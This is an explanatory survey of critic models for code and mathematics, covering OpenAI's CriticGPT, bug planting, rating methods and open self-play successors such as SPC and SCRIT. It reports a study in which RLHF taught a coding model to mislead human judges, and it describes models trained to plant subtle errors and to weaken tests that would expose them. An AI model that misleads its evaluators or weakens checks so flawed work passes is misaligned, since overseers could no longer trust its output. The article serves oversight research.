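# Open critic models for code and mathematics after OpenAI's CriticGPT

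## What a critic model is and how OpenAI built CriticGPT

A critic model is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed answer, then writes a critique explaining what is wrong with the answer. CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in June 2024, is a critic model from the GPT-4 family built to find mistakes in Python code from ChatGPT. OpenAI meant the critiques for the contractors whose ratings of ChatGPT's answers guide its further training. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the technical account. OpenAI did not release the training data. Groups outside the company have since trained critics for code and mathematics on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and train further, and most have used different training methods.

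### Why raters miss errors

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate a sample of the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Using a reward model saves money, since training needs far more judgements than people could supply. But because the reward model learns from human ratings, an error that raters habitually overlook doesn't lower an answer's score, and a style that hides errors can even raise it.

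Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on programming problems. In a pilot study they saw that people judged programs largely by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after this training, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. The share of correct programs barely rose. The students spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from its predecessor, so they did not put less time into judging the later programs. Models trained on true correctness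 misled people far less often, which suggests that the weak ratings were the cause.

Newer tools have not made people much better at this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed tasks with a coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these tasks, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their hidden defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Because the researchers planted the defects, the study measures how often people catch such mistakes, not how often agents make them.

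OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), argues that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to see. Work on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. McAleese and colleagues, who developed CriticGPT, use the term for training models that help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. Its meaning has since shifted, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses it for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, which need not involve a person reading anything. CriticGPT was built to help people, but many of the later open critics fit this newer sense better.

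### Critics, generators and reward models

The generator is the model whose answers are criticized. For CriticGPT, that was ChatGPT. OpenAI started both models from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model's parameters, and then trained them for different tasks.

A reward model takes in much the same material as a critic but returns a single number. That is enough for a training algorithm but of little use to a human rater, who can tell from a low score that something may be wrong, but not what it is or whether the score is deserved. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a low score on the fourth line of a proof shows the rater where to look, but not why. A critique describes in words where the problem is and why it is a problem. The rater can check this claim against the code, but may also believe it when it is false.

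CriticGPT's training also involved a reward model, which scored critiques. Critics and reward models overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, 2025) reports that trained critics work as accurate "generative reward models", so a critic's written text can provide a verdict on an answer. The two still serve different purposes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later OpenAI code reviewer, treats automatic checks during training and reviews for working programmers as separate design problems, arguing that a training check can be over-sensitive, while a reviewer has to avoid false alarms or people will stop reading it.

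### The /safedir example

McAleese and colleagues illustrate CriticGPT with a small security task. The task was to write a Python function that returns the file at a given path, but only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer converted the path to an absolute path with abspath(), then used startswith() to check whether the result began with "/safedir", and raised an error if it did not.

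This test has two flaws that are easy to miss. It does block attempts to climb out of the directory with "..", because abspath() resolves those before the test. But it only compares characters, so a file in a neighbouring directory called "/safedir_private" passes because its path starts with the same eight characters. A symbolic link, which is a file system entry that redirects to another location, can also sit inside "/safedir" and lead anywhere on the machine.

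CriticGPT's comment on the line with startswith() described the check as insecure, named both the links and the similarly named directories as ways to exploit it, and recommended commonpath() "or a more robust method of path containment". The documentation for Python's *os.path* module supports the diagnosis. It warns that a related function, which also compares paths one character at a time, is not secure for this purpose, and it recommends commonpath(). However, commonpath() is only a partial fix. It compares whole directory names, which solves the problem of similarly named directories, but neither it nor abspath() follows symbolic links. The programmer needs realpath() for that. A rater who relied only on the critique would have rejected the answer for good reasons but could have approved a repair that was still unsafe.

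This bug is a natural error, a mistake that a model makes on its own while trying to answer correctly. The task comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a study in which 47 programmers attempted it, 33 of them with an AI assistant. The assistant, an older OpenAI model, often made the same mistake of checking only how the path began. Among the people with the assistant, 12% wrote secure solutions, compared with 29% of those without it. The groups were small, and the gap on this task was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the participants' background.

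CriticGPT also objected that the answer's code opened the file for reading only, which "ignores potential use-cases", and that printing error messages could expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues concede that these comments overstate the severity of the issues. A nitpick is a true but trivial criticism, while a false alarm, which OpenAI's researchers call a hallucinated bug, is a criticism of something that isn't wrong. The complaint about read-only access is hard to classify because the request didn't specify whether the caller would want to write to the file.

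### Planting the bugs

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques in 2022, two years before CriticGPT. For CriticGPT, the researchers added RLHF, larger models and answers from real ChatGPT training tasks. They chose code partly because people can verify a reported bug more easily than a complaint about an open-ended conversation, and partly because buggy code does practical harm.

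OpenAI began with question-and-answer pairs from ChatGPT's RLHF data. It kept a response if at least half its lines were Python, took the largest block of code as the answer and discarded the surrounding text. For a large part of the data, a contractor then inserted a subtle bug into the code. OpenAI calls this step tampering. It produces an inserted error, a mistake whose location and nature are known in advance.

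McAleese and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT had written a function that returns a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changed one expression so that the function made a single empty list and repeated it n times. The output looks identical when printed, but all n entries are now the same list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. The contractor wrote about the bug as if they had found it in a code review.

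The contractor then tested the bug's difficulty by running an existing critic on the altered code. If the critic found the bug, the contractor tried to plant a trickier one. OpenAI asked that the critic miss each bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement was lenient, since a bug caught twice in three attempts still passed, and OpenAI did not strictly enforce it. McAleese and colleagues still report that the procedure made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. They replaced the critic used in this test twice during the months of data collection, so many of the bugs in the training data were chosen to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

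The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug, which the researchers call the gold critique. The form did not show who had written each critique, but contractors almost certainly recognised their own. They typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters later did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or more complete. OpenAI also collected comparisons on unaltered answers, but a critic trained only on those did worse.

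OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model to predict how people would rank critiques for overall quality. The training data included all the critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary rating data as the computing budget allowed. In the last stage, OpenAI trained CriticGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, the model writes many critiques, and the algorithm adjusts its parameters to make critiques that the reward model scores highly more likely, while limiting how much any single update can change the model. Most of the reported results also use a search over several candidate critiques at answer time, and McAleese and colleagues label the version without this search "RL only".

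CriticGPT was rewarded for overall quality as raters judged it. Finding the planted bug raised the reward only because raters, who could see a description of the bug, tended to prefer critiques that mentioned it. Style, length and tone could also influence the ranking. The researchers reported how often raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques overall, but for most of the project their main measure was whether a critique named the planted bug.

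### What the raters scored

McAleese and colleagues rate critiques with a form that has six questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7, followed by a space for the rater's reasons. They use an example to explain why a single score is not enough. One critique of a faulty program describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim, while another contains nothing false but mentions only two quibbles.

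| What the question measures | What the rater decides | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion | Whether the critique points out one particular bug, described to the rater beforehand | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether the critique leaves out any clear and severe problem | Problems missing | All problems mentioned |
| Nitpicks | Whether it contains at least one | No | Yes |
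| False alarms | Whether it contains at least one "fake problem" | No | Yes |
| Concision | How wordy it is | Very wordy | Very concise |
| Overall quality | How good it is beside the other critiques on the screen | The worst | The best |

Critique-bug inclusion is the narrowest of these measures and the one raters agreed on most, presumably because they only have to judge whether a critique mentions one described bug. It requires a known bug, which tampering supplies. Comprehensiveness covers every serious problem in the code, including those nobody has written down, so how well raters can judge it depends on how well they understand the program. Longer critiques tend to score higher on both measures, but they also tend to be more likely to contain a nitpick or a false alarm. For the overall mark, raters were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise.

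The form records only whether a critique contains any nitpicks and whether it contains any false alarms. A critique with one invented bug gets the same answer as a critique with five, so the form gives the share of critiques with a false alarm but not the number of false alarms per critique. This weakness matters for any comparison with later critics.

OpenAI used the marks mainly to compare critiques of the same answer, because people are more consistent within one comparison than across many. If one critique gets a 2 for comprehensiveness and its neighbour a 1, the first wins on that attribute; a tie counts as half a win for each. The researchers summarise the results as Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If critics A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A's critique is

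1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. To check the raters' work, a more experienced reviewer went over a random sample of their tasks, which was 14% for the median contractor.

The researchers tested critics on two collections of code. Human Inserted Bugs consists of tampered answers that they had held out from training. Human Detected Bugs consists of ChatGPT answers with natural errors, where an earlier rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear fault. In both cases, raters saw a description of the known bug.

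### What OpenAI made public

The paper includes the rating form, a few sample critiques and a table of token counts for the training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one), but not the dataset itself. In their list of future directions, McAleese and colleagues explain that they could not release it because it came from the training data of the public version of ChatGPT. Neither the paper nor the announcement provides the model's weights or any code, and no later release is known. An outside group trying to repeat the work would also lack the prompt that OpenAI gave its critics, the full instructions to raters and the sizes of the models, which the paper gives only as fractions of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-4.

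CriticGPT did not become a product. Trębacz, who had worked on it, and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that it had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". OpenAI offers CriticGPT's successor, which can search a whole code repository and run the code, as a feature of its coding service, Codex.

The paper doesn't report the number of training problems, but readers can estimate it from the token table by dividing the total length of all questions by the average question length. The same method gives an estimate of the number of critiques.

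| | Unmodified answers | Answers with inserted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, total tokens | 528,000 | 798,900 |
| Questions, mean tokens | 92.45 | 109.58 |
| Implied number of problems | about 5,700 | about 7,300 |
| Model critiques, total tokens | 5.2 million | 6.8 million |
| Model critiques, mean tokens | 225.55 | 310.36 |
| Implied number of model critiques | about 23,000 | about 22,000 |

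The estimates are consistent with one another. They imply four model critiques for each unmodified answer and three for each tampered one, as the procedure would produce if raters always saw four critiques and one of the four on tampered code was the contractor's own. The contractors' critiques total 916,000 tokens at an average of 125.89 tokens each, which again gives about 7,300 critiques.

CriticGPT's specialised training data covered some 13,000 problems, about 56% of which had inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues write that the "large majority" of the data came from tampering, which seems inconsistent with that figure. Counting tokens instead of problems raises the share only to about 60%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The programs were short. Tampered answers averaged 396 tokens, roughly a screenful of code, and 95% of them had 660 or fewer.

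## The case for planting errors on purpose

Planting bugs added a slow manual step to OpenAI's data collection. The researchers could have skipped it and asked contractors to rank critiques of ChatGPT's unmodified answers. But they wanted a method that would also work on long, open-ended tasks, where no test suite or answer key can show whether an answer is right. Inserting an error works there because the person who inserts it knows at least one thing that is wrong with the answer, even if nobody could say whether the original was correct.

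### Problems with unmodified answers

McAleese and colleagues give four reasons against training a critic only on unmodified answers. One is that raters' preferences depend partly on style, so a critic can win more comparisons without finding more bugs.

Raters also struggle to check obscure claims. In one of the paper's sample critiques, CriticGPT objected that a short encryption program imported its library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and threw away the tag that lets a recipient detect altered messages. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a false alarm, but they don't say which. To tell, a rater would have to know both the library's history and the encryption mode.

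Omissions are harder still to judge, because a rater has to find a serious problem independently to notice that a critique left it out. OpenAI's contractors often could not do this. They took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, yet without help they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

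The last reason to plant errors is that many ChatGPT answers contain no serious bugs. Ranking critiques of those answers may teach a critic not to invent problems, but it can't teach the critic to find serious bugs.

Planting a bug helps with most of these problems. Every tampered program has a fault worth finding, and according to OpenAI's announcement, the person who planted it can easily tell which critiques caught it. Style can still sway the ranking, but the rater now also knows whether each critique found the bug. Planting helps much less with obscure claims. If a critique names the planted bug and then makes three other claims, those three are as hard to judge as before.

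The contractors' ratings fit this account. McAleese and colleagues measured how often two people comparing the same pair of critiques preferred the same one. Raters often disagreed about critiques of low-rated answers drawn at random from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed much more about critiques of code that had an inserted bug and a written description of it. The two sets of answers differ in other ways too, so the description may not explain the whole gap.

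OpenAI could have used an existing bug collection, but the code in it may look quite unlike a language model's, whereas tampering changes only a small part of a program that ChatGPT wrote. The company also had natural errors that its raters had already flagged, but these included only errors that a person had noticed. They were less severe on average than the inserted bugs, and contractors working without help were more likely to write a comprehensive critique of code that contained them. A critic trained only on flagged errors would get little practice on the ones that raters miss, which are the reason for building a critic.

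Planting bugs could still fail if the edits left traces, since a critic might learn to recognise edited code instead of faulty code. To check, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a program had been edited. Small classifiers did poorly, so the bugs had no obvious giveaway, although performance improved steadily with size. The researchers then looked at the tenth of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still named the inserted bug in about 54% of these cases, so the critics weren't just relying on the same cues as the classifier.

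### OpenAI's test without inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues also trained versions of CriticGPT using only comparisons of critiques written for unmodified code. These critics did far worse than those whose training included code with planted bugs, both on planted bugs and on natural errors that raters had detected. The result on natural errors matters more, because a critic trained on planted bugs has an obvious advantage when tested on them.

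The paper describes this result in a few sentences and gives no scores. GPT-4 marked the critiques using the questions that human raters answered in the main experiments. The researchers chose not to collect human ratings for critics that had done so badly. GPT-4's marking is probably adequate for critique-bug inclusion but less convincing for comprehensiveness and false alarms, where it could make the same mistakes as the GPT-4-family critics it was marking.

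Leaving out the tampered problems also removes more than half of CriticGPT's specialised training data. McAleese and colleagues say that the comparison holds "at our compute budget", but they don't say whether they collected more unmodified answers to replace them. Some of the deficit may therefore come from having less data.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that without a reference bug, raters agree less about which critique is better, so the reward model learns from noisier rankings and gives the critic poorer guidance. They didn't test this explanation separately. If it is right, planting bugs helps more in projects that rely on human rankings, because it makes those rankings more consistent, than in projects that grade critiques by running code or consulting a reference solution. The experiment is good evidence for planting within OpenAI's own procedure, but it doesn't show that every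 critic needs planted errors.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the bugs their contractors planted were quite different from those a model makes naturally. They proposed training models to insert the bugs instead, which they thought would produce errors closer to natural ones.

### Self-Play Critic

In April 2025, Chen, Zhang and colleagues carried out this proposal for mathematics in *SPC*, short for Self-Play Critic. Their system consists of two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step of a solution to make it wrong. The other, the critic, reads the problem, the solution so far and the latest step, then writes a short analysis and declares the step correct or incorrect.

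Ordinary language models are not very good at making subtle mistakes on request, so the researchers first taught the sneaky generator with examples from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of about 800,000 steps from model-written solutions that people have marked as right or wrong. It includes many pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution. For each pair, GPT-4 picked one of five error types (logical error, calculation error, misunderstood condition, wrong rule or formula, or wrong approach) and wrote out how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. GPT-4 was told not to reveal that it had already seen the incorrect step. Supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 of these examples gave the sneaky generator its initial ability to make subtle mistakes.

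The wrong steps in PRM800K are natural errors that models made while attempting the problems. SPC's planted errors therefore begin as imitations of natural ones, which is close to what OpenAI had hoped automated planting would produce.

The critic also began with supervised training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote long critiques of PRM800K steps, and GPT-4o condensed them. The researchers kept only the roughly 21,800 critiques whose verdict matched the human label. The initial training of both models depended on human labels and a proprietary model, so Chen and colleagues' claim that SPC removes the need for manual step-by-step labels is true only of the self-play rounds.

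Each step the sneaky generator alters must be checked to confirm that it is now wrong. Human checking would be slow, and a model acting as judge would bring its own biases, so Chen and colleagues use the model that wrote the solution, which they call the solver. It completes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They accept the altered step as an error only if the solver reaches the right answer in at least 75% of attempts from the original step and in none from the altered one.

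This test is strict, but it measures whether a step misleads the solver, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is false. If the solver notices a false step and recovers even once, the researchers discard the example. A true but misleading statement could pass. The test also needs problems with known final answers, so it doesn't extend to the open-ended tasks that motivated OpenAI's approach.

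Altered steps that pass the solver test go to the critic. If the critic calls the step incorrect, it receives +1 and the sneaky generator −1. If it accepts the step, the rewards are reversed. The critic is also given unaltered steps from correct solutions, since otherwise it could win every game by rejecting everything. The sneaky generator also loses when its altered step fails the solver test, and this penalty turned out to be necessary. The share of altered steps that derailed a 7-billion-parameter solver rose from 21.5% at the start to 33.6% after two rounds. When the researchers left failed alterations out of the first round of training, the share fell to 12.1%.

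SPC uses offline reinforcement learning, which means that the models first play a large number of games and the algorithm then trains them on the recorded results. For a recorded critique y of an input x, the update has the weight

(π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x)) × (R − b − β·KL).

R is the reward, either +1 or −1, and b is the average reward over all samples, so training makes a critique more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. The fraction is the critique's probability under the model now in training (π_θ) divided by its probability under the model that wrote it (π_old), which corrects for the model having changed since the game. KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed earlier version, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training discourages that movement.

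The reward depends only on the critic's verdict, not on whether its written analysis identifies the planted error, so a critic can get +1 for rejecting the faulty step for the wrong reason. When OpenAI's raters marked critique-bug inclusion, they did check whether the critique identified the error. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the starting critic accepts a faulty step and the final critic correctly explains the logical error, but they don't measure how often the explanations are right.

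### Results and the balance of the game

Chen and colleagues tested the critics on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions by 12 language models in which people have marked the errors. The usual task is to find the first error in a complete solution, but in this test the critics judged single steps, so the results are not comparable with ordinary ProcessBench scores. The test used 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps, so guessing would score 50%. The scores below are averages over the benchmark's four sets of problems.

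| Critic | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompting only | 62.8% |
| SPC, round 0 | Supervised start | 70.8% |
| SPC, round 1 | One round of games | 76.8% |
| SPC, round 2 | Balanced second round | 77.7% |
| Alternative second round | Unbalanced games | 72.0% |

The initial supervised training accounts for 8 points of the improvement over the original model, and the games for another 6.9, almost all from the first round. With 3,400 test steps, sampling error is about 0.7 points on each score, so the 0.9-point gain in round 2 could easily be chance. The final critic scored higher than GPT-4o (70.1%) and the DeepSeek model that drafted its training critiques (75.2%). An average like this can hide a critic's tendency to reject too many correct steps.

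Part of the first-round gain came from how the researchers arranged the data. They had the critic write four critiques of each altered step and kept examples where some verdicts were right and others wrong, so the critic could learn from contrasting responses to the same input. Without this pairing, the score after round 1 was 75.0%.

The second round of self-play initially made the critic worse. Chen and colleagues had the two newly trained models play each other, but the critic was already much stronger, and the sneaky generator won only 13.2% of games. A critic trained on games from both rounds scored 72.0%, down from 76.8% and barely above its score before any self-play. The researchers suggest that it overfitted, since it learned little from errors it could already catch.

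Chen and colleagues then had the improved sneaky generator play the original critic, and it won 32.5% of games. They trained the original critic on data from both rounds, which produced the 77.7% version. The "round 2" critic therefore started from the same point as the round 1 critic but had more varied games to learn from. They attribute the difference between 72.0% and 77.7% to balance, which is plausible, although they tried only these two pairings.

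OpenAI had a similar problem with the contractors who planted bugs by hand, so they tested their bugs against a critic that the company updated along the way. Automating the planting removes the contractors' labour, but someone still has to keep the bugs at a useful level of difficulty.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) later set a planter against a process reward model instead of a critic. Both were based on Llama-3.1-8B, and they took turns training for five updates each. Half of the reward model's training data consisted of correct steps, and the other half came from the current planter and earlier versions, which were included to keep the reward model from forgetting errors it had learned to spot. The planter received +1 for a wrong step that fooled the reward model, 0 for one that it caught and −1 for a step that was still correct. Models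 that used the finished reward model to choose their steps were on average 3.4 points more accurate across several mathematics benchmarks than with the best competing reward model. The researchers judged whether a step was wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution, a rougher test than SPC's.

### Planted bugs in code

Researchers were training models to plant bugs in code well before CriticGPT. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes BugLab, in which one model chooses a small edit that will break a Python function and a second model tries to locate and undo it. The edits substitute a wrong variable, operator or constant, or swap the arguments of a function call. The first model learns to choose the edits that are hardest for the second to locate and undo. BugLab's detector outperformed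 one trained on randomly inserted bugs when tested on 2,374 real bugs, and it found 19 previously unknown bugs in open-source packages. But its false-positive rate was about 98%, too high for practical use. BugLab's code is public, but the system does not write critiques.

More recent projects have mostly used planted bugs to train models that repair code. The most ambitious is Self-play SWE-RL, described in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025). A single model both plants the bugs and fixes them. To plant a bug, it explores a software repository, removes some code or reverts an old change, and then weakens the tests that would have exposed the damage. To fix the bug, it is given the original tests and has to make the code pass them again.

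Wei and colleagues build the balance of the game into the planter's reward. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that fix a valid bug, the reward is

1 − 1.8s when s is between 0 and 1, and −0.8 when s is exactly 0 or 1.

The planter's reward is therefore 0.55 for a bug that a quarter of the solver's attempts fix, −0.35 for one that three quarters fix, and −0.8 for one that all or none fix. This pushes the planter towards bugs that are hard for the solver but still possible to fix, which means harder bugs as the solver improves. The planter's instructions also mattered. When the researchers merely asked for bugs, the planter settled into superficial one-line changes.

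Training raised the model's solve rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software issues. Both gains are in repairing code, but the model never learns to explain a bug to a reader. Wei and colleagues left out natural-language bug descriptions because a program can't easily evaluate free-form text.

Several other projects have the same aim. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to plant and fix bugs, and found that the planted bugs became less realistic unless real examples guided the planter. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) uses real bug fixes to train a model to turn the corrected file back into the faulty one. *BugPilot* (2025) has coding agents produce bugs for repair training, and reports that accidental bugs trained models more efficiently than deliberate ones. In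 *CyberForge* (2026), a collection of 1,034 planted security flaws in C and C++ projects raised a 31-billion-parameter open model's patching success rate from 58.0% to 72.7%. Each flaw comes with an attack that works on the altered program but not on the original, so the flaw is almost certainly real.

By contrast, no published open-weight code critic appears to have learned from deliberately planted bugs, probably in large part because text is hard to grade. A test suite can check whether a repair works, but not whether a paragraph describes the right bug. SPC avoids this problem by grading only the verdict. The coding company Cognition and its partner Applied Compute took a different approach when they trained SWE-check, a bug detector, from an open-source model. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training procedure compares each bug the detector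 reports with a list of known bugs. Those are natural errors that the developers traced back from later fixes, but the same comparison would work for planted bugs, whose descriptions the planter could supply.

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest method to planting errors in the training of a code reviewer. The researchers took changes that developers had already accepted into public projects and had GPT-4o write its own version of each from a description of its purpose. GPT-4o then compared the two versions and turned the differences into review comments and a checklist of points that a good review should cover. The researchers trained a reviewer on 41,700 such examples and rewarded it for covering the checklist. Like planting, this gives the trainer a written list of faults in advance. But the researchers didn't ask GPT-4o to make mistakes, and some differences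 from the accepted version may be equally good ways of writing the code.

Other code critics learn from errors that nobody planted. The critic in *ExecuCritic* (2026), for instance, trains alongside a coding model on the mistakes that model currently makes, so the errors change as the coder improves. Researchers lose the exact knowledge of each bug that planting gives them, but they don't have to make artificial bugs resemble real ones.

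No open project appears to have repeated OpenAI's full pipeline, in which people both planted the bugs and ranked the critiques. The labour required is one likely reason. OpenAI collected data over several months from contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. It is also unclear whether the company still uses the method, since Trębacz and colleagues do not mention planted bugs in their account of its later code reviewer. SPC used a model instead of people to plant errors, and a right-or-wrong verdict instead of human rankings. This made the process far cheaper, but the reward did not measure the quality of the written critique.

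## The case for criticising real errors with the right answer in hand

Other researchers use natural errors instead of planted ones, and give whoever writes the training critiques help that the finished critic does not get. That help may be a reference solution (a known correct answer), labels that mark which steps are wrong, or the greater ability of a stronger teacher model. Most of this work is in mathematics, where large collections of problems come with answers that a program can check.

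### A worked example

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example in which the problem is to count the positive integers x for which x² + 4x + 4 is less than 20.

| | |
|---|---|
| Wrong solution | Rewrites the inequality as (x + 2)² < 16 and concludes that five values of x satisfy it |
| Correct solution | Rewrites it as (x + 2)² < 20. The left side is 9 for x = 1, 16 for x = 2 and 25 for x = 3, so the answer is two |
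| Critique | Step 1, which restates the inequality, is correct. Step 2 is wrong, because the right side should still be 20. The final answer should be 2, not 5 |

Someone writing a critique with the correct solution alongside can see at once that the attempt has 16 where it should have 20, and doesn't have to redo the algebra and risk repeating the mistake.

The critique stops at the first error, as most critics of this kind do, and so misses a second mistake in the solution. Only x = 1 satisfies the faulty inequality (x + 2)² < 16, so the answer of five doesn't follow from that inequality either.

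### Rubber-stamping

Language models that criticise without help often approve wrong work. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "rubber-stamping" in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. They saw it in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, particularly on problems close to or beyond the limit of what the model could solve.

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model passed 94.4% of the correct solutions to olympiad-level problems from ProcessBench but located the first error in only 26.9% of the wrong ones. The 7-billion-parameter version passed 86.4% of the correct solutions and located the first error in 15.0% of the wrong ones. In some of the misses, the critic objected to the wrong step rather than approving the solution. Yang and colleagues found that the critiques mostly repeated the reasoning of the step under review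 instead of testing it.

### How SCRIT builds its training data

In Tang and colleagues' method, SCRIT ("self-evolving critic"), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes critiques while shown a correct solution, and is then trained to write them without one.

SCRIT's problems come from NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000 problems ranging from primary-school exercises to olympiad questions. NuminaMath's own solutions are unreliable, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct solve the problems again and kept an answer only if a reward model scored the solution above a threshold. This left 452,000 problems. When people checked a sample of 100, about 85% of the answers were right, and the same procedure was about 75% accurate on standard benchmarks. About 15% to 25% of SCRIT's reference answers may therefore be wrong.

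Seven open-weight models, some with only 1.5 billion parameters, then wrote one solution each to every problem. Tang and colleagues sorted the solutions by final answer and dropped any problem without at least one right and one wrong solution. They also capped each model's contribution at 50,000 right and 50,000 wrong solutions. The result was 665,000 problem-solution pairs, half with right solutions and half with wrong ones, and all the errors were natural.

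Each solution gets a reference, chosen at random from the other solutions that reached the accepted answer. Correct solutions get one too, so the critic also practises approving sound work that may take a different route from the reference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then writes its critique in four stages:

1. **Reference analysis.** The model studies the reference and notes the key concepts, the critical steps and the likely pitfalls.
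2. **Step critique.** It checks the other solution one step at a time and stops at the first error, which it classifies and explains.
3. **Conclusion.** It declares the whole solution right or wrong and gives the number of the first wrong step.
4. **Correction.** It keeps the original solution up to the error and finishes it properly.

The analysis comes first because solutions to the same problem can look different while relying on the same ideas. Tang and colleagues want the model to understand those ideas before it judges a solution.

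Having the reference doesn't always produce a good critique. Sometimes the model approves every intermediate step and then declares the last one wrong because the answer doesn't match the reference. The verdict is right, but the critique doesn't show how to find the error. To filter out such critiques, the researchers give the correction back to the same model without a reference, and keep the critique only if the model finds no errors in the correction.

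This check is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the model's unaided criticism, the weakness that prompted the project. A model that accepts wrong solutions may also accept wrong corrections. As the paper defines it, the check doesn't compare the correction with the accepted answer, although the researchers had one for every problem. The check does catch some bad critiques. In one published case, the critique missed the first error in a trigonometry problem and its correction ended in a contradictory answer, which the model flagged.

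| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Problems with an accepted answer | 452,000 |
| Problem–solution pairs | 665,000 |
| Critiques that passed the check | 342,000 |
| Critiques used for training | 170,000 |

About 51% of the critiques passed. The rate was 91.8% for GSM8K's primary-school problems, 27.1% for olympiad problems, and only 15.5% where the seven models had all given different answers. The training data is therefore thinnest on the problems where critics most need practice. This may do less harm than expected, because in small trials with 10,000 examples, training on easier problems first raised the error-identification score by 2.1 points, while starting with harder ones lowered it by the same amount.

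Tang and colleagues made a final cut to 170,000 examples, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. For fine-tuning, they removed the reference and the model's analysis of it, and trained the model to produce the step critiques, conclusion and correction from the problem and solution alone. The model thus learns to write critiques without the reference it previously needed.

### What SCRIT gained

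Tang and colleagues used two kinds of test. In the first, the critic reads a solution to a mathematics or science problem and writes a correction, which counts as a success if its final answer is right. In the second, the critic also has to find the first wrong step, and the result is an F1 score,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the accuracy on wrong solutions and b the accuracy on right ones. A critic that approves everything scores zero. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini served as a comparison.

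| Test | Before training | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction accuracy, wrong solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Correction accuracy, right and wrong solutions mixed | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Correction accuracy, the model's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |
| Error identification, F1 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

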